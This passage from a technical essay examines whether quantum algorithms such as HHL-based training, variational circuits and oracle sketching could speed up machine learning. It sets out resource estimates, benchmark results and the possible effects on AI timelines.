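Here u⊗u is the list of all products of two weights, u⊗u⊗u is the list of all products of three, and the F's are tables of coefficients. F₀ comes from the gradient at the starting point, and F₁ comes from the curvature, which is how the gradient changes as the weights move. In a deep network the exact polynomial becomes unmanageable. If each neuron squares its input, the degree roughly doubles with every layer, reaching about 2,000 after ten layers. In practice one would use a low-degree approximation near the current weights and update the approximation as they move.

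The second step, Carleman linearization, treats every product of weights as a new variable. Take a single weight x with the update

x → 0.9x + 0.1x²

and call x² a new variable y. The update for x is now linear: 0.9x + 0.1y. But y needs an update of its own, and squaring the rule for x gives 0.81x² + 0.18x³ + 0.01x⁴. The last two terms would require further variables, and so on forever. The method therefore cuts the series off. If it drops everything above x², the rule for y is y → 0.81y. Starting from x = 0.5, ten steps of this linear version give 0.237, while the true update gives 0.267. Keeping more powers would bring the two closer.

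If training starts at x = 1.5, the true weight grows without limit, but the linear version eventually falls to zero, however many powers it includes. So the method works only if the training is stable to begin with.

With many weights, the list of variables gets very long. A million weights have 10¹² products of two and 10¹⁸ products of three. The third step makes it longer still, by stacking all the training steps into a single equation

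Mx = b

where b contains the starting weights and the constant terms, and x contains the variables at every step from first to last. For 100 steps, x has about 10²⁰ entries. No classical computer could store it, but 67 qubits have enough amplitudes to hold it.

### Solving the system and reading out the weights

Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd published a quantum algorithm for equations of this form in 2009, and it goes by their initials, HHL. It relies on the fact that a symmetric matrix has special directions, called eigenvectors, along which it only stretches or shrinks a list of numbers. (M is not symmetric, so one first embeds it in a symmetric matrix of twice the size.) Solving the equation then means splitting b into these directions and dividing each part by its stretching factor λ. HHL does this as follows:

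1. It loads b as a quantum state, which is automatically a superposition of the special directions.
2. A routine called phase estimation writes the λ of each direction into a second group of qubits.
3. The machine rotates a helper qubit by an angle that depends on λ, so that one of its two states gets an amplitude proportional to 1/λ.
4. It undoes step 2 and measures the helper. If the result is the right one, the amplitudes of the remaining qubits are proportional to the solution x. Otherwise it starts again.

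The number of gates grows only as a power of the logarithm of the size of M. The speedup is exponential because a classical solver has to write down every entry of x at least once.

The result is a quantum state, however, so each measurement requires a new run of the whole algorithm. Liu and colleagues propose a readout in two stages. In the first, each measurement reveals the position of one nonzero weight, and large weights turn up more often than small ones. If there are r nonzero weights of similar size, finding them all takes about r ln r runs, or about 460 for a hundred weights. The second stage applies random gates before measuring and estimates the sizes and signs of the weights from the statistics. This takes about r³/ε² runs for an error of ε, so a hundred weights with an error of 1% require about 100³/0.01² = 10¹⁰ runs.

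### The conditions

In the standard warning about HHL, a 2015 commentary titled *Read the fine print*, Scott Aaronson points out that the exponential speedup disappears unless four conditions hold, concerning the input, the sparsity of the matrix, its condition number and the output. Liu and colleagues respond to each condition in turn.

The input must be quick to load and look up. If only r weights are nonzero, a circuit of roughly r log n layers of gates can load them. Loading a dense list would need QRAM. HHL also has to look up entries of M while it runs, so there must be a quick way to calculate any entry. Liu and colleagues assume that an explicit formula for the gradient is available, and admit that this may not hold for complicated networks.

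Sparsity means that each row of M has few nonzero entries. In training, each weight's update can then depend on only a few combinations of other weights. In an ordinary network it depends on a huge number of them, so the developer first has to prune the network by setting most of its weights to zero.

The condition number κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest factor by which M stretches a vector. If some λ is tiny, dividing by it magnifies small errors, and HHL must run longer to compensate. Liu and colleagues show that when training is fully stable, κ is at most 2(T + 1) for T steps, or 202 for 100 steps.

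The output also has to be small. If r, the number of nonzero weights at the end of training, grows with the size of the model, the r³ in the readout cancels the gain.

Carleman linearization adds a fifth condition, which is that errors must shrink from one step to the next. Physicists call this dissipation. The curvature of the loss determines whether errors shrink. Gradient descent shrinks a small deviation in directions where the loss curves upwards, like the floor of a valley, but enlarges it where the loss curves downwards, like the top of a ridge. A deviation that grows by 1% a step is 2.7 times as large after 100 steps and about 21,000 times as large after 1,000.

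Liu and colleagues tested how well a real network meets these conditions. They took an image-recognition network with about 7.5 million weights, trained it classically on pictures from 100 categories, and set all but the largest 10% of the weights to zero. They then continued training on classical computers, measuring the curvature to estimate how fast the linearization error would grow in a quantum version. The estimated error fell at first, while the stable directions outweighed the unstable ones, then rose exponentially as the unstable directions took over. Their remedy is to read out the weights every 100 steps and start again. The network's accuracy dropped after each readout, but by less as training progressed. For a larger network of 103 million weights, they measured only the curvature at the start.

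This is decent evidence that early training is more stable than one might fear, but much weaker evidence that the theorem applies. The pruned network kept about 745,000 weights, and by the readout formula, achieving a 1% error would take 4×10²¹ runs every 100 steps. The error estimate also left out the directions in which the loss is almost flat, because they were so numerous that they would have dominated it. The stronger of the two theorems, which has T in place of T², allows no flat directions.

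The sparsity that the quantum method requires may also make it unnecessary, because if only a hundred weights end up mattering, an ordinary computer might be able to train just those. Liu and colleagues argue that a classical shortcut is unlikely, because a classical method that could efficiently solve every stable nonlinear equation of this type could also simulate any quantum computer. But that argument concerns the hardest equations of the type, and those that arise from pruned networks may be far easier. In their supplementary material, they accept that an efficient classical method restricted to the r relevant weights might exist. Such a method would have to know which weights these are, and in their experiment the pruned ones were free to grow back, so the objection isn't decisive. It still seems to me the weakest point of the proposal.

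### What it would cost on a real machine

Wolf and colleagues put numbers on the method. They used 100 training steps, a cutoff at products of three weights, errors of 1%, and a model of which only 100 weights are nonzero. Their three comparisons include more and more of the work:

| What the comparison includes | Classical rival | Weights at the crossover | Time at the crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
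| The linear solver alone | Classical solver for the same equation | about 10³ | about 10⁹ seconds (30 years) |
| The solver, loading and readout | Classical solver for the same equation | about 10⁶ | about 10¹⁹ seconds (300 billion years) |
| The full training pipeline | Ordinary gradient descent | about 10²¹ | over 10²⁰ seconds (3 trillion years) |

The first two rows show that HHL beats a classical solver, but at a task that a classical developer would never set. Nobody trains a network on a classical computer by writing out all the products of three weights and solving for them. By Wolf and colleagues' formula, ordinary gradient descent would finish the same 100 steps on a thousand weights in about three minutes on the same slow processor.

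The time in the second row follows from a short calculation. The solver works by repeating an elementary simulation step, and the number of repetitions is

√(320/3) × π × κ² × s / ε²

where s is the number of nonzero entries in a row of M. With 100 nonzero weights, s is about 3 × 100² = 30,000. Putting in κ = 202 and ε = 0.01 gives 4×10¹⁴ steps. Each takes about 1,800 T gates for a model of a million weights, so one run needs 7×10¹⁷ T gates. At 10 nanoseconds each, that is 7×10⁹ seconds, or about 230 years. The readout multiplies this by 10¹⁰ runs, for a total of 7×10¹⁹ seconds, which Wolf and colleagues round down to 10¹⁹.

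In the third row, classical training takes about 0.18 seconds per weight for its 100 steps. The quantum time hardly depends on model size and has risen only to about 1.8×10²⁰ seconds. The two times are equal at 10²¹ weights. Meta's LLaMA, one of the language models that Wolf and colleagues cite to illustrate the cost of training, has 65 billion weights. A model at the crossover point would be 15 billion times as large, and all but a hundred of its weights would be zero.

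### Why the exponential advantage disappears

HHL needs the coefficients in M and b before it can solve the equation, and these include the gradient at the starting point. For a general neural network, the only known way to get this gradient is to run training examples forwards and backwards through the model on a classical computer, which takes time proportional to n. The whole quantum pipeline therefore takes time proportional to n, just like ordinary training, despite the logarithm in the theorem.

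The remaining saving is a constant factor. The quantum pipeline calculates one gradient for every 100 steps, while ordinary training calculates one at each step, so the saving can't exceed about a hundredfold. Wolf and colleagues hope that models somewhat above the crossover size could still save "a few orders of magnitude", but their settings limit the saving to two orders of magnitude. Even this limit is generous, because they count only the work of calculating the gradient. They assume that a formula provides the information about pairs and triples of weights in the tables F₁ and F₂.

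Pruning fewer weights increases the quantum time, which grows as r⁵ because the number of entries per row grows as r² and the number of readout runs as r³. If 10% of the weights are nonzero, r⁵ grows as fast as n⁵, and Wolf and colleagues find no crossover at any size with either the classical solver or ordinary training. They calculate that the full pipeline can have a crossover with ordinary training only if r grows more slowly than the fifth root of n, which is about 250 when n is a trillion.

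### Whether the estimate is fair

Several of the assumptions strongly favor the quantum computer. Wolf and colleagues assume that a T gate takes 10 nanoseconds, although 20 microseconds, which is 2,000 times longer, is more plausible for superconducting machines. They also assume that the helper states that T gates consume (magic states) are always ready and take no resources to produce, that looking up an entry of M takes a single T gate, and that training is fully stable. They leave out the runs in which HHL fails and the measurements that return an earlier training step instead of the last one. If a measurement is about equally likely to return any step, the second omission alone favors the quantum computer by a factor of about 100.

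The classical computer performs only 10⁹ operations a second. A GPU that performs 10¹⁵ would raise the crossover from 10²¹ weights to about 10²⁷. Wolf and colleagues suggest that parallel processing could drastically reduce the crossover times. But as with search, faster classical hardware only moves the crossover to larger problems.

Two other assumptions make the quantum computer look slower. The estimate uses an older type of solver, whose running time grows with κ²/ε², because no one has published a full resource estimate for the newer one that Liu and colleagues had in mind. The newer solver's running time grows roughly with κ × log(1/ε). Ignoring unknown constants, this would cut each run from 230 years to a little under five hours, a factor of about 400,000. The estimate also assumes that a single quantum computer does all the runs in sequence. The readout runs don't depend on each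 other, so a developer with a thousand machines could finish them a thousand times sooner.

The readout could also improve. The r³ comes from one technique. The theoretical minimum number of runs needed to read out r numbers grows only as r/ε², which for a hundred weights means a million runs instead of ten billion.

If both improvements arrive in full and the quantum computer keeps its 10-nanosecond gates, the crossover against a single GPU running 10¹⁵ operations a second is at roughly 2×10¹⁷ weights and a run of 1,000 years. With a thousand machines on each side, the run takes one year, but the model still has to be about three million times the size of LLaMA. This is a rough calculation, not a published estimate, and the unknown constants could shift it by a few powers of ten either way. Neither the hundredfold ceiling nor the requirement that almost all the weights be zero depends on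 these numbers.

Wolf and colleagues name the changes that would help most. One is to find a training problem with so much structure, such as symmetry or shared weights, that a short formula gives the coefficients without a classical gradient calculation. Of the changes they list, only this one could restore the exponential advantage, and no such formula is known for ordinary neural networks. Another is to redesign the pipeline to use partial results instead of the full readout. A third is to run linear solvers across many connected quantum processors, which would require fast links and error correction between the processors. Because 100 steps are far too few to train a model, a real run would need many such rounds, each with its own gradient, loading and readout.

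### What theorems on shallow networks add

Other researchers have proved exponential advantages for learning problems without using HHL, but it is hard to find such a problem that resembles anything people want to learn. Liu and colleagues mention an earlier proof for classifying data, which works only on a problem built around the discrete logarithm, a calculation used in cryptography. They know of no practical use for data with that structure.

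*Quantum advantage for learning shallow neural networks with natural data distributions* (Lewis, Gilboa and McClean, 2025) comes closer. Its network has a single layer, and in the simplest case the output is the cosine of a weighted sum of the inputs. The task is to learn the hidden weights from examples. Classical gradient descent is bad at this because the cosine oscillates quickly. A slightly wrong guess fits the examples about as poorly as a completely wrong one, so the loss is almost flat and its slope barely indicates where the right weights are. Lewis and colleagues prove that, for inputs from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, gradient methods need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of inputs, provided the hidden weights are large enough.

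Lewis and colleagues' quantum algorithm finds the hidden weights using the quantum Fourier transform, an operation that picks out the frequencies in a quantum state. Gradient descent then only has to fit how strongly each frequency contributes. The number of queries grows roughly in proportion to the number of inputs. Earlier theorems mostly required uniformly distributed inputs, and there is provably no quantum advantage for arbitrary distributions. Lewis and colleagues extend the advantage to Gaussian, logistic and some other common distributions, as long as they are fairly flat.

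This is still a long way from training a language model. The quantum learner receives its examples as a superposition of all possible inputs with their correct outputs, each weighted by how often it occurs. A collection of text is stored as separate samples, and turning it into such a superposition brings back the data-loading problem. The method also assumes that the correct output is a periodic function of one weighted sum, and nobody has a comparably simple description of what a language model should compute. The proof that the problem is hard for classical algorithms covers only gradient methods and, for Gaussian inputs, a somewhat wider class of statistical methods. Lewis and colleagues expect it to be hard for other classical algorithms too, but leave the proof to future work.

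The advantage arises because gradient descent fails on these functions. Gradient descent works very well on language models, so the theorem gives little reason to expect a speedup in training them.

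## What small quantum computers can do for machine learning

Quantum search and quantum training both need far more gates than any existing machine can run. Two other lines of research are aimed at small machines. The older one trains short quantum circuits like neural networks, which today's chips can run. The newer one began in April 2026 with *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*, by Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues. The paper's method needs fewer than 60 logical qubits for real datasets, and it saves memory rather than time.

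### How to train a quantum circuit

A variational circuit has gates with adjustable angles, which act as its weights. *Quantum-Inspired Self-Attention in a Large Language Model* (Kuznetsov, Ismagilov and Campos, 2026) describes how quantum and classical computers usually share the work of training one. The quantum computer runs the circuit many times with the current angles and averages the measurements. The classical computer calculates a loss from these averages, changes the angles to lower it, and sends the new angles back. Because the classical computer does everything else, the circuit can be short enough to finish before errors ruin the result.

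Backpropagation doesn't work on a quantum computer in the ordinary way, because it needs the intermediate values of the calculation, and measuring them would destroy the state. Take a single qubit that starts in |0⟩ and rotates by an angle θ. If 0 counts as +1 and 1 as −1, the average result is cos θ. To find the slope, the machine runs the circuit at two shifted angles and halves the difference:

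½[cos(θ + π/2) − cos(θ − π/2)] = −sin θ

This is the exact slope, but it takes two sets of runs for every angle. A circuit with 1,000 angles needs 2,000 sets of runs for one training step. Calculating all the slopes of a classical network takes only about three times as much computation as running it once.

### Barren plateaus

In 2018 Jarrod McClean of Google and colleagues found a worse problem, which they called a barren plateau. In a large circuit with random angles, the slopes are almost zero nearly everywhere, so they give the optimiser almost no guidance on how to adjust the angles.

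The slopes become tiny because a random circuit spreads the state over all 2ⁿ amplitudes of its n qubits, so the average of a simple measurement is close to zero whatever the angles are. The variance of that average is about 1/2ⁿ, which makes a typical slope about 1/√(2ⁿ). Averaging over S runs leaves a statistical error of about 1/√S, so distinguishing the slope from zero takes roughly 2ⁿ runs. That is about 1,000 runs for 10 qubits and about 10¹⁵ for 50. At a microsecond per run, measuring the slope for one angle at one training step on 50 qubits would take about 36 years.

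Ways to avoid plateaus include keeping the circuit shallow, building in a symmetry, and starting with all the angles near zero. In 2023 Marco Cerezo and colleagues reviewed the known remedies in *Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?* and argued that circuits that provably avoid plateaus can often be simulated on a classical computer. A plateau appears when the calculation spreads over an exponentially large space. The remedies confine the calculation to a small part of that space, which a classical computer can usually keep track of.

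A classical computer can predict a measurement of one qubit in a shallow quantum circuit, even if the circuit has a thousand qubits. Suppose that in each layer a qubit can affect only its immediate neighbours on a line. After three layers, the measurement depends on at most seven qubits, so the classical computer needs only 2⁷ = 128 amplitudes to predict it.

Cerezo and colleagues did not prove that this always happens. In some of their cases the classical computer first needs a batch of measurements from a quantum device, and a clever choice of starting angles might find a good region that a random start would miss. In *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning*, Tomašev, McClean and Bausch (2026) more cautiously describe a possible trade-off between making a circuit easy to train and making it beat classical computers. They cite a 2025 experiment with circuits that did both.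 Zhao and colleagues, several of whom worked on that experiment, list it among speedups on highly contrived problems, which seems fair. The trade-off has exceptions, but nobody has found one for a task that an AI developer would care about.

### What the benchmarks found

Many papers have nevertheless reported that a small variational circuit beats a classical model. In 2024, Joseph Bowles, Shahnawaz Ahmed and Maria Schuld tested such claims by simulating 12 popular quantum models on 160 small datasets. They found that ordinary classical models did better overall, without special tuning. They also removed the gates that entangle the qubits, or link them so that no qubit has a state of its own. Circuits without these gates are easy to simulate, yet they often did as well as the originals or better.

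Later results look similar. *Quantum Computing for Network Security Classification* (2026) describes near-term quantum kernels as only comparable to classical ones. Quantum kernels use a quantum circuit to measure how alike two items are. The most ambitious tests of 2026 put quantum circuits inside language models. In *Multi-head Quantum Neural Networks* (2026), Amoussou, Aizpurua and colleagues replaced parts of a large model. In *Can Quantum Layers offer Performance and Security Advantages in Vision-Language Models?* (2026), Syfullah and Khalil worked with a small model that answers questions about images. Kuznetsov and colleagues used a tiny language model trained on Shakespeare.

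| Experiment | Host model | Quantum part | Where it ran | Classical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoussou and colleagues | 30 billion weights | 32 circuits of 8 qubits | Trained on a simulator, partly run on a 156-qubit IBM chip | Classical network of the same size mostly a few percent better |
| Syfullah and Khalil | 0.9 billion weights | One layer of 4 or 8 qubits | Simulator | 80.7% accuracy at best, against 78.4% |
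| Kuznetsov and colleagues | Six small blocks, 16 characters of context | Circuits of 2 or 4 qubits | Simulator | Classical imitation of the circuit about equally good |

None of the three shows a speedup, and none could have shown a quantum one, because a laptop can easily simulate eight qubits, which have only 256 amplitudes.

Amoussou and colleagues, most of whom work for the quantum software company Multiverse Computing, state that they claim no quantum advantage. They replaced eight neighbouring blocks of the model's 48, about 16% of its weights, with a module that has 145,281 trainable numbers. Perplexity, the effective number of equally likely next tokens (lower is better), rose by less than 1% on a standard test. The rise was small partly because those eight blocks contribute little. Deleting them without replacing them makes perplexity only about 8% worse than with the module.

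A harder test replaced a single, more important block. Perplexity was 9.23 with the trained circuits, 8.99 with the entangling gates switched off, and 9.08 with all the angles frozen at random values, so untrained circuits did slightly better than trained ones. Most of these controls come from one training run, so they aren't a reliable way to rank the variants. But they agree with what Bowles and colleagues found and suggest that the classical parts around the circuits do the learning.

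Running the circuits on the IBM chip took three submissions per token, at about a minute and a half each, so a 15-token answer takes more than an hour. The perplexity test would need about a million submissions, or nearly three years, so all the perplexity figures come from the simulator. On the chip, the model's first choice of token matched the unmodified model's 28 times out of 30 over two 15-token answers, as often as in the simulation.

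Syfullah and Khalil report the only gain in accuracy over a standard classical baseline that might interest a developer. Their best circuit beat full classical training by 2.3 percentage points, or 25 of the 1,097 test questions. But they tried 16 combinations of circuit and position in that comparison, and the other 15 scored between 78.2% and 79.2%. A classical method that needs less computing scored 79.0%. They trained each model once and used the same questions to choose the best version and to report its score. Chance seems the most likely explanation for the gain.

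The hybrid models took between 3.2 and 7.8 hours to train, while the classical model took 6.6 hours. The shorter times don't count as a speedup, because the hybrid runs stopped after two rounds without improvement, while the classical run stopped after five.

Kuznetsov and colleagues claim a loss 13 times lower than that of a standard model. Their best version is a classical imitation of a quantum circuit, so it would not count as quantum-accelerated AI even if the result held up. The simulated quantum versions took orders of magnitude longer to train. The reported loss of 0.16 per character also looks implausible. At that loss, the model gives the correct next character a geometric mean probability of about 85% after seeing at most 16 characters, and people can't predict English nearly that well. The researchers say they are uncertain why their method works, and the result needs independent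 replication.

### QRAM and dequantization

Variational circuits avoid the data-loading problem by taking in only a little data at a time. Each circuit in the 30-billion-weight model takes in 64 numbers. Algorithms with a proven exponential speedup usually need the whole dataset in superposition, and most would rely on QRAM to provide it.

A QRAM query attaches the right contents to every address in a superposition:

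Σ aₓ|x⟩|0⟩ → Σ aₓ|x⟩|f(x)⟩

Here f(x) is the content of cell x and aₓ is the amplitude of its address. The best-known design is a tree of quantum switches that guide the query to the cells. For a billion cells the tree has 30 levels, so a query could be quick. But the tree also has about a billion switches, all of which have to preserve superpositions. If every switch needed a logical qubit made of 300 physical ones, the memory would need about 300 billion physical qubits. Zhao and colleagues add that the classical processors needed to keep a QRAM running could often solve the original problem without it.

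In 2018 Ewin Tang showed that even a working QRAM might not bring an exponential speedup. She was studying a quantum algorithm that makes recommendations for shops or film services. It works on a huge table of customers and products, and assumes that a few underlying tastes explain most of the table. The algorithm ran exponentially faster than any known classical method. Tang tried to prove that no classical method could match it, but instead found one that came close.

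Tang gave the classical computer an equally convenient data structure. Suppose a row of the table contains the numbers 3 and 4. As a quantum state, it has amplitudes 0.6 and 0.8, so a measurement picks the first entry 36% of the time and the second 64% of the time. A classical computer can pick entries with the same odds if someone has stored the running totals of the squares, and the quantum algorithm needed that preparation anyway. From a modest number of these picks, Tang's algorithm builds a small table that approximates the big one. Its running time also grows with a power of the logarithm of the table's size.

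Researchers call this dequantization. They have since dequantized quantum algorithms for several other machine-learning tasks, including a version of principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation in a dataset. The quantum versions may still be faster by a large polynomial factor, and the method doesn't carry over to the sparse equations that HHL is meant to solve. But since 2018, claims of an exponential speedup for machine learning have been hard to trust without a proof that no classical algorithm can match it.

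### Learning from data without storing it

Zhao and colleagues avoid both problems with quantum oracle sketching, a method that needs no QRAM because it never stores the dataset. The team comes from Caltech, MIT, Google and the start-up Oratomic, and includes Babbush, McClean and Neven, who had helped show how little a quadratic speedup is worth.

Imagine a table of N cells, each containing 0 or 1. Many quantum algorithms need an operation that flips the sign of the amplitude for every cell containing 1, as in the first step of Grover's algorithm. One such operation is a query. Oracle sketching builds it from M randomly chosen entries:

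1. A sample arrives, consisting of a cell number x and its content f(x).
2. If f(x) is 1, the machine rotates the phase of the amplitude for cell x by a small angle, πN/M. All the other amplitudes stay as they are.
3. The machine discards the sample and waits for the next one.

With 1,000 cells and a million samples, each rotation is π/1,000. Each cell turns up about 1,000 times, so the rotations for a cell containing 1 add up to about π, a half-turn of phase that flips the sign. The number of times a cell turns up varies by about 3% by chance, but more samples reduce the error.

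In general, this much randomness would ruin the quantum state, and a single query would need about N² samples, which would cancel any advantage. Here, each rotation affects only its own cell, so errors in different cells don't build up. Zhao and colleagues show that N/ε samples are therefore enough for an error of ε, up to a constant factor.

An algorithm with Q queries has to make each one Q times more accurate to keep the total error at ε. Each query then takes about NQ/ε samples, and the total is

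M ≈ NQ²/ε

Doubling the number of queries therefore quadruples the number of samples needed. Zhao and colleagues prove that no method of turning random samples into queries can improve on this quadratic scaling.

For classification, the machine uses these queries to look up the data and labels, then runs a linear solver related to HHL. This produces a quantum state whose amplitudes are the classifier's weights. Reading out every weight would waste the effort, so the researchers use classical shadows. They apply random gates to the state, measure it, record the short result, and repeat with fresh samples. An ordinary computer can later use these records to estimate how strongly the weights overlap with any new item that has only a few nonzero features.

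The usual version of this technique loses the sign of the overlap, which a review classifier needs to distinguish praise from complaint. Zhao and colleagues preserve the sign by adding a helper qubit that makes the weights interfere with a reference state. Only the training then needs a quantum computer, and the finished classifier is a small classical file.

### What the theorems prove

A quantum computer whose size grows with a power of log N can solve a system of N linear equations using roughly N samples. A classical computer using that many samples needs memory of at least about N⁰·⁹⁹, and the same is true for any other exponent below 1. For classification and principal component analysis, the bound depends in the same way on the number of features, D. With a million features, D⁰·⁹⁹ is about 870,000, but the theorem leaves out constant factors, so it doesn't give the exact memory needed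 for a particular dataset.

The proof starts from a puzzle that scatters every useful fact over a block of about N noisy samples. A classical machine with S bits of memory can carry at most S bits from one block to the next. After M samples it has crossed about M/N boundaries, so it has collected at most S × M/N bits. If the puzzle requires Q_C bits and the machine sees only the NQ² samples that the quantum computer used, then

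S ≥ Q_C/Q²

up to a constant. For Grover's search, Q_C is about N and Q is about √N, so the bound is about 1 and there is no memory advantage. An advantage needs a speedup in queries that is better than quadratic. Zhao and colleagues use a problem called Forrelation, for which the quantum computer needs a constant number of queries and the classical one nearly N, and show that classification and the other tasks can contain this problem in disguise.

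This is a stronger kind of result than the case for a quantum advantage in factoring, which depends on nobody finding a fast classical method. Unlimited time doesn't help the classical machine, because it has already discarded the information it needs. If the data keep changing while the correct answer stays the same, a classical machine with too little memory needs more samples than any fixed power of N.

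The theorems require sparse, well-conditioned data and test items that are not too close to the boundary between the two classes. Principal component analysis also needs a rough first guess at the answer. The quantum method works on any dataset that meets its conditions, but the proof that classical machines fail uses specially built datasets. It does not establish whether film reviews are hard for classical machines to classify with little memory.

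Zhao and colleagues compared the memory that quantum and classical methods need to analyze 50,000 IMDb film reviews and gene activity in 68,000 blood cells. They estimate that oracle sketching would need fewer than 60 logical qubits for either task. Classical methods that store the whole table needed up to a million times as many memory units. The streaming methods they tested, which discard each sample after use as oracle sketching does, needed about 10,000 times as many for the same accuracy. More elaborate streaming methods raised accuracy by at most seven percentage points at medium memory sizes, which did not close the gap.

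Nobody ran the 60-qubit circuits or simulated them, which would be beyond any classical computer. The researchers calculated the exact solution classically and relied on their proof that the quantum method would converge to it. They also left methods designed for these datasets to future work, and such methods could need less memory.

The comparison counts one logical qubit as equal to one stored number, but a logical qubit is far more expensive. At a millionfold saving, 60 logical qubits would replace 60 million numbers, which take up 240 megabytes at four bytes each and would fit on any phone. The saving would have to be much larger to justify buying a quantum computer.

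### Memory is the gain, and time is the cost

The saving grows quickly with the size of the dataset. By the researchers' formula, doubling both the number of items and the number of features adds only two or three qubits. They suggest that a few hundred logical qubits could outperform extremely large classical systems if running time is ignored, but the running time could be impractically long. By the same formula, 200 logical qubits could handle about 10²⁸ items of sparse data. Reading that many items at a billion a second would take more than twenty times the age of the universe.

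Oracle sketching has to read the data, as a classical computer does, so its running time grows at least in proportion to N. Zhao and colleagues say that a classical machine with enough memory has a comparable running time, and may be faster in practice because its gates are faster. The quantum computer is much faster only when the classical machine lacks that memory.

Suppose the table has 10¹³ entries, about as many as there are tokens in the training text of a large language model. At one microsecond per sample, a single pass takes 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. Ten queries with a total error of 10% would take around 1,000 passes, or more than 300 years. One microsecond per sample is also optimistic. If each rotation takes 30 logical gates of 20 microseconds each, a single pass takes 190 years.

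A run that long would need about 100 logical qubits with extremely low error rates. If the error-correction trend from October 2026 continued, it would take roughly 50,000 physical qubits to provide them. That is far fewer than the nearly one million needed to break encryption, which affects who could afford such a machine. Running time could be a smaller obstacle than these figures suggest, because most of the rotations can happen in any order and a larger machine might do many at once. Zhao and colleagues leave a full running-time estimate to future work.

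*Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching* (Markidis, 2026) examines what today's machines could do. The quantum state has to survive the entire stream of data, including any pauses while the machine waits for the next sample. The samples also have to control a computation that is already running, whereas most quantum computers accept a finished circuit and return the results later. Markidis therefore tried an offline version, in which a classical computer first collects the samples and turns them into a circuit, but this gives up the proven memory advantage.

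Even so, 1,024 samples from a table of 512 cells produced a circuit about a million gates deep. Merging repeated samples of the same cell cut this to about 420,000, but today's processors manage a few thousand gates. A circuit with spare qubits would probably need far fewer gates per sample, so Markidis's figure reflects current compilers and chips more than the method's limits. His accuracy results were encouraging in a simulated test of matching related DNA sequences, where the method was right 99% of the time after 8,192 samples, about half the number of sequence fragments in the collection.

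Other follow-ups are mostly theoretical. *Four Ways to Stream* (2026) uses the same accumulation of small rotations for a problem in which the data stream determines when a query happens, so the machine must keep one state ready while it builds the next. *Exponential Quantum Memory Advantage for Late-Graph Smoothness and Spectral Estimation* (2026) applies the method to graph problems. *Quantum Computing for Network Security Classification*, which estimates memory use on network-attack data, has the least favourable result. Oracle sketching did not always need less memory than a classical streaming method, because dropping rare features can make the classical method's memory use very small.

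The best uses may be in science, where particle colliders and telescopes produce more data than anyone can keep. AI developers can keep theirs, since ten trillion tokens take up about 40 terabytes, which fits on a few hard disks. They run short of the fast memory beside their chips, which holds the weights during training, and a method that reduced the memory needed a thousandfold would matter a great deal. But the classifier in these theorems only adds up weighted features and checks the sign of the total, and principal component analysis is linear too. The theorems don't extend to language models, which apply nonlinear steps in dozens of layers.

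## What a speedup would do to AI timelines

None of the quantum methods described so far would make a large language model cheaper to train, but a better algorithm could. Its effect on AI timelines would depend on how much time it saved and whether quantum computers arrived early enough for it to matter.

Sevilla and Moreno apply their black-box view of quantum computers to AI capabilities as well as to alignment. They expect something like a compute overhang, in which a stock of computing power suddenly makes known but impractical algorithms usable. They expect no "insight overhang". Researchers using quantum computers might be able to run methods they had dismissed as too slow, but are unlikely to learn from them how to build an intelligent system.

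Sevilla and Moreno think this could still be dangerous if those methods are more opaque or less safe. A developer who can't design a good planning program might search through a trillion random programs for one that passes a set of tests. Nobody would know why the chosen program works or what it does outside the tests. Developers train the billions of weights in today's leading systems by gradient descent, and the result is already opaque. They don't use the design from first principles that Sevilla and Moreno contrast with raw search. A quantum search would also have to be larger than the crossover point for Grover's algorithm, which is far beyond any search developers now run.

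### How much time a speedup saves

Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. If a new algorithm halves the computation that a task needs, effective compute doubles. Suppose it grows g-fold a year, and then quantum computing multiplies it by s all at once. Ordinary growth would have taken

ln(s) / ln(g) years

to do the same, so that is the time saved.

The table uses three growth rates. The first, g = 15, multiplies fivefold growth from spending and better chips by threefold growth from better algorithms. Both factors are round assumptions. The second rate leaves out the gain from algorithms, and the third includes only Moore's law.

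| Speedup s | g = 15 | g = 5 | g = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 months | 5 months | 1.5 years |
| 10 | 10 months | 17 months | 4.9 years |
| 100 | 20 months | 2.9 years | 9.8 years |
| 1,000 | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 14.7 years |

Even a tenfold speedup, which would be a remarkable result, would save less than a year at the fastest of these rates. The chart that Gabor and colleagues cited in 2020 showed elevenfold annual growth, not counting better algorithms. With a further threefold gain each year from algorithms, the same speedup would save about eight months.

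The speedup s has to apply to all of a developer's computing, at the same cost. If a developer owns a million GPUs and one quantum computer that does the work of a thousand GPUs, s is 1.001.

Usually a quantum computer could also take over only part of the work. Amdahl's law gives the overall speedup when a fraction f of the work runs s times faster:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If f is 30%, even an infinitely fast quantum computer can't speed up the other 70% of the work, so the overall speedup is at most 1/0.7 = 1.43. That saves about seven weeks at g = 15. A tenfold overall speedup requires f to be at least 90%. Matrix multiplication makes up more than 90% of training, so speeding it up would meet that requirement, but no known quantum method does this at a realistic size.

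A speedup also can't bring advanced AI forward to a date before the quantum computer exists. If advanced AI would otherwise arrive at the start of 2035 and a tenfold speedup becomes available in mid-2034, the speedup saves at most six months, rather than the ten months the formula gives.

### What the model leaves out

The biggest omission is that a quantum speedup can grow with the size of the problem. With a quadratic speedup, a quantum computer that performs ten times as many steps can search a list a hundred times as long. If quantum computers became g times faster each year, the lists they could search would become g² times longer each year. AI progress that depended on such searches would then go twice as fast, a much larger effect than a one-off gain.

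However, AI developers have expanded their computing largely by buying more chips, and this works less well for quantum search. Ten quantum computers that divide a list between them can search a list only ten times as long as one can in the same time, and the same is true of GPUs. The quantum advantage therefore stays at a fixed factor as machines are added, and the simple formula applies again.

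With an exponential speedup, the accelerated part of the work would take almost no time on large problems, and the rest would limit the overall speedup, as in Amdahl's law. But the law assumes that developers keep doing the same mix of work. They would probably redesign their systems to rely more on the computations that had become fast, which would raise f, the accelerated share of the work. This is the overhang that Sevilla and Moreno had in mind, and the model could badly underestimate it.

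If AI systems speed up their own development, however, g rises over time and a fixed speedup saves less time.

### What the machines have shown so far

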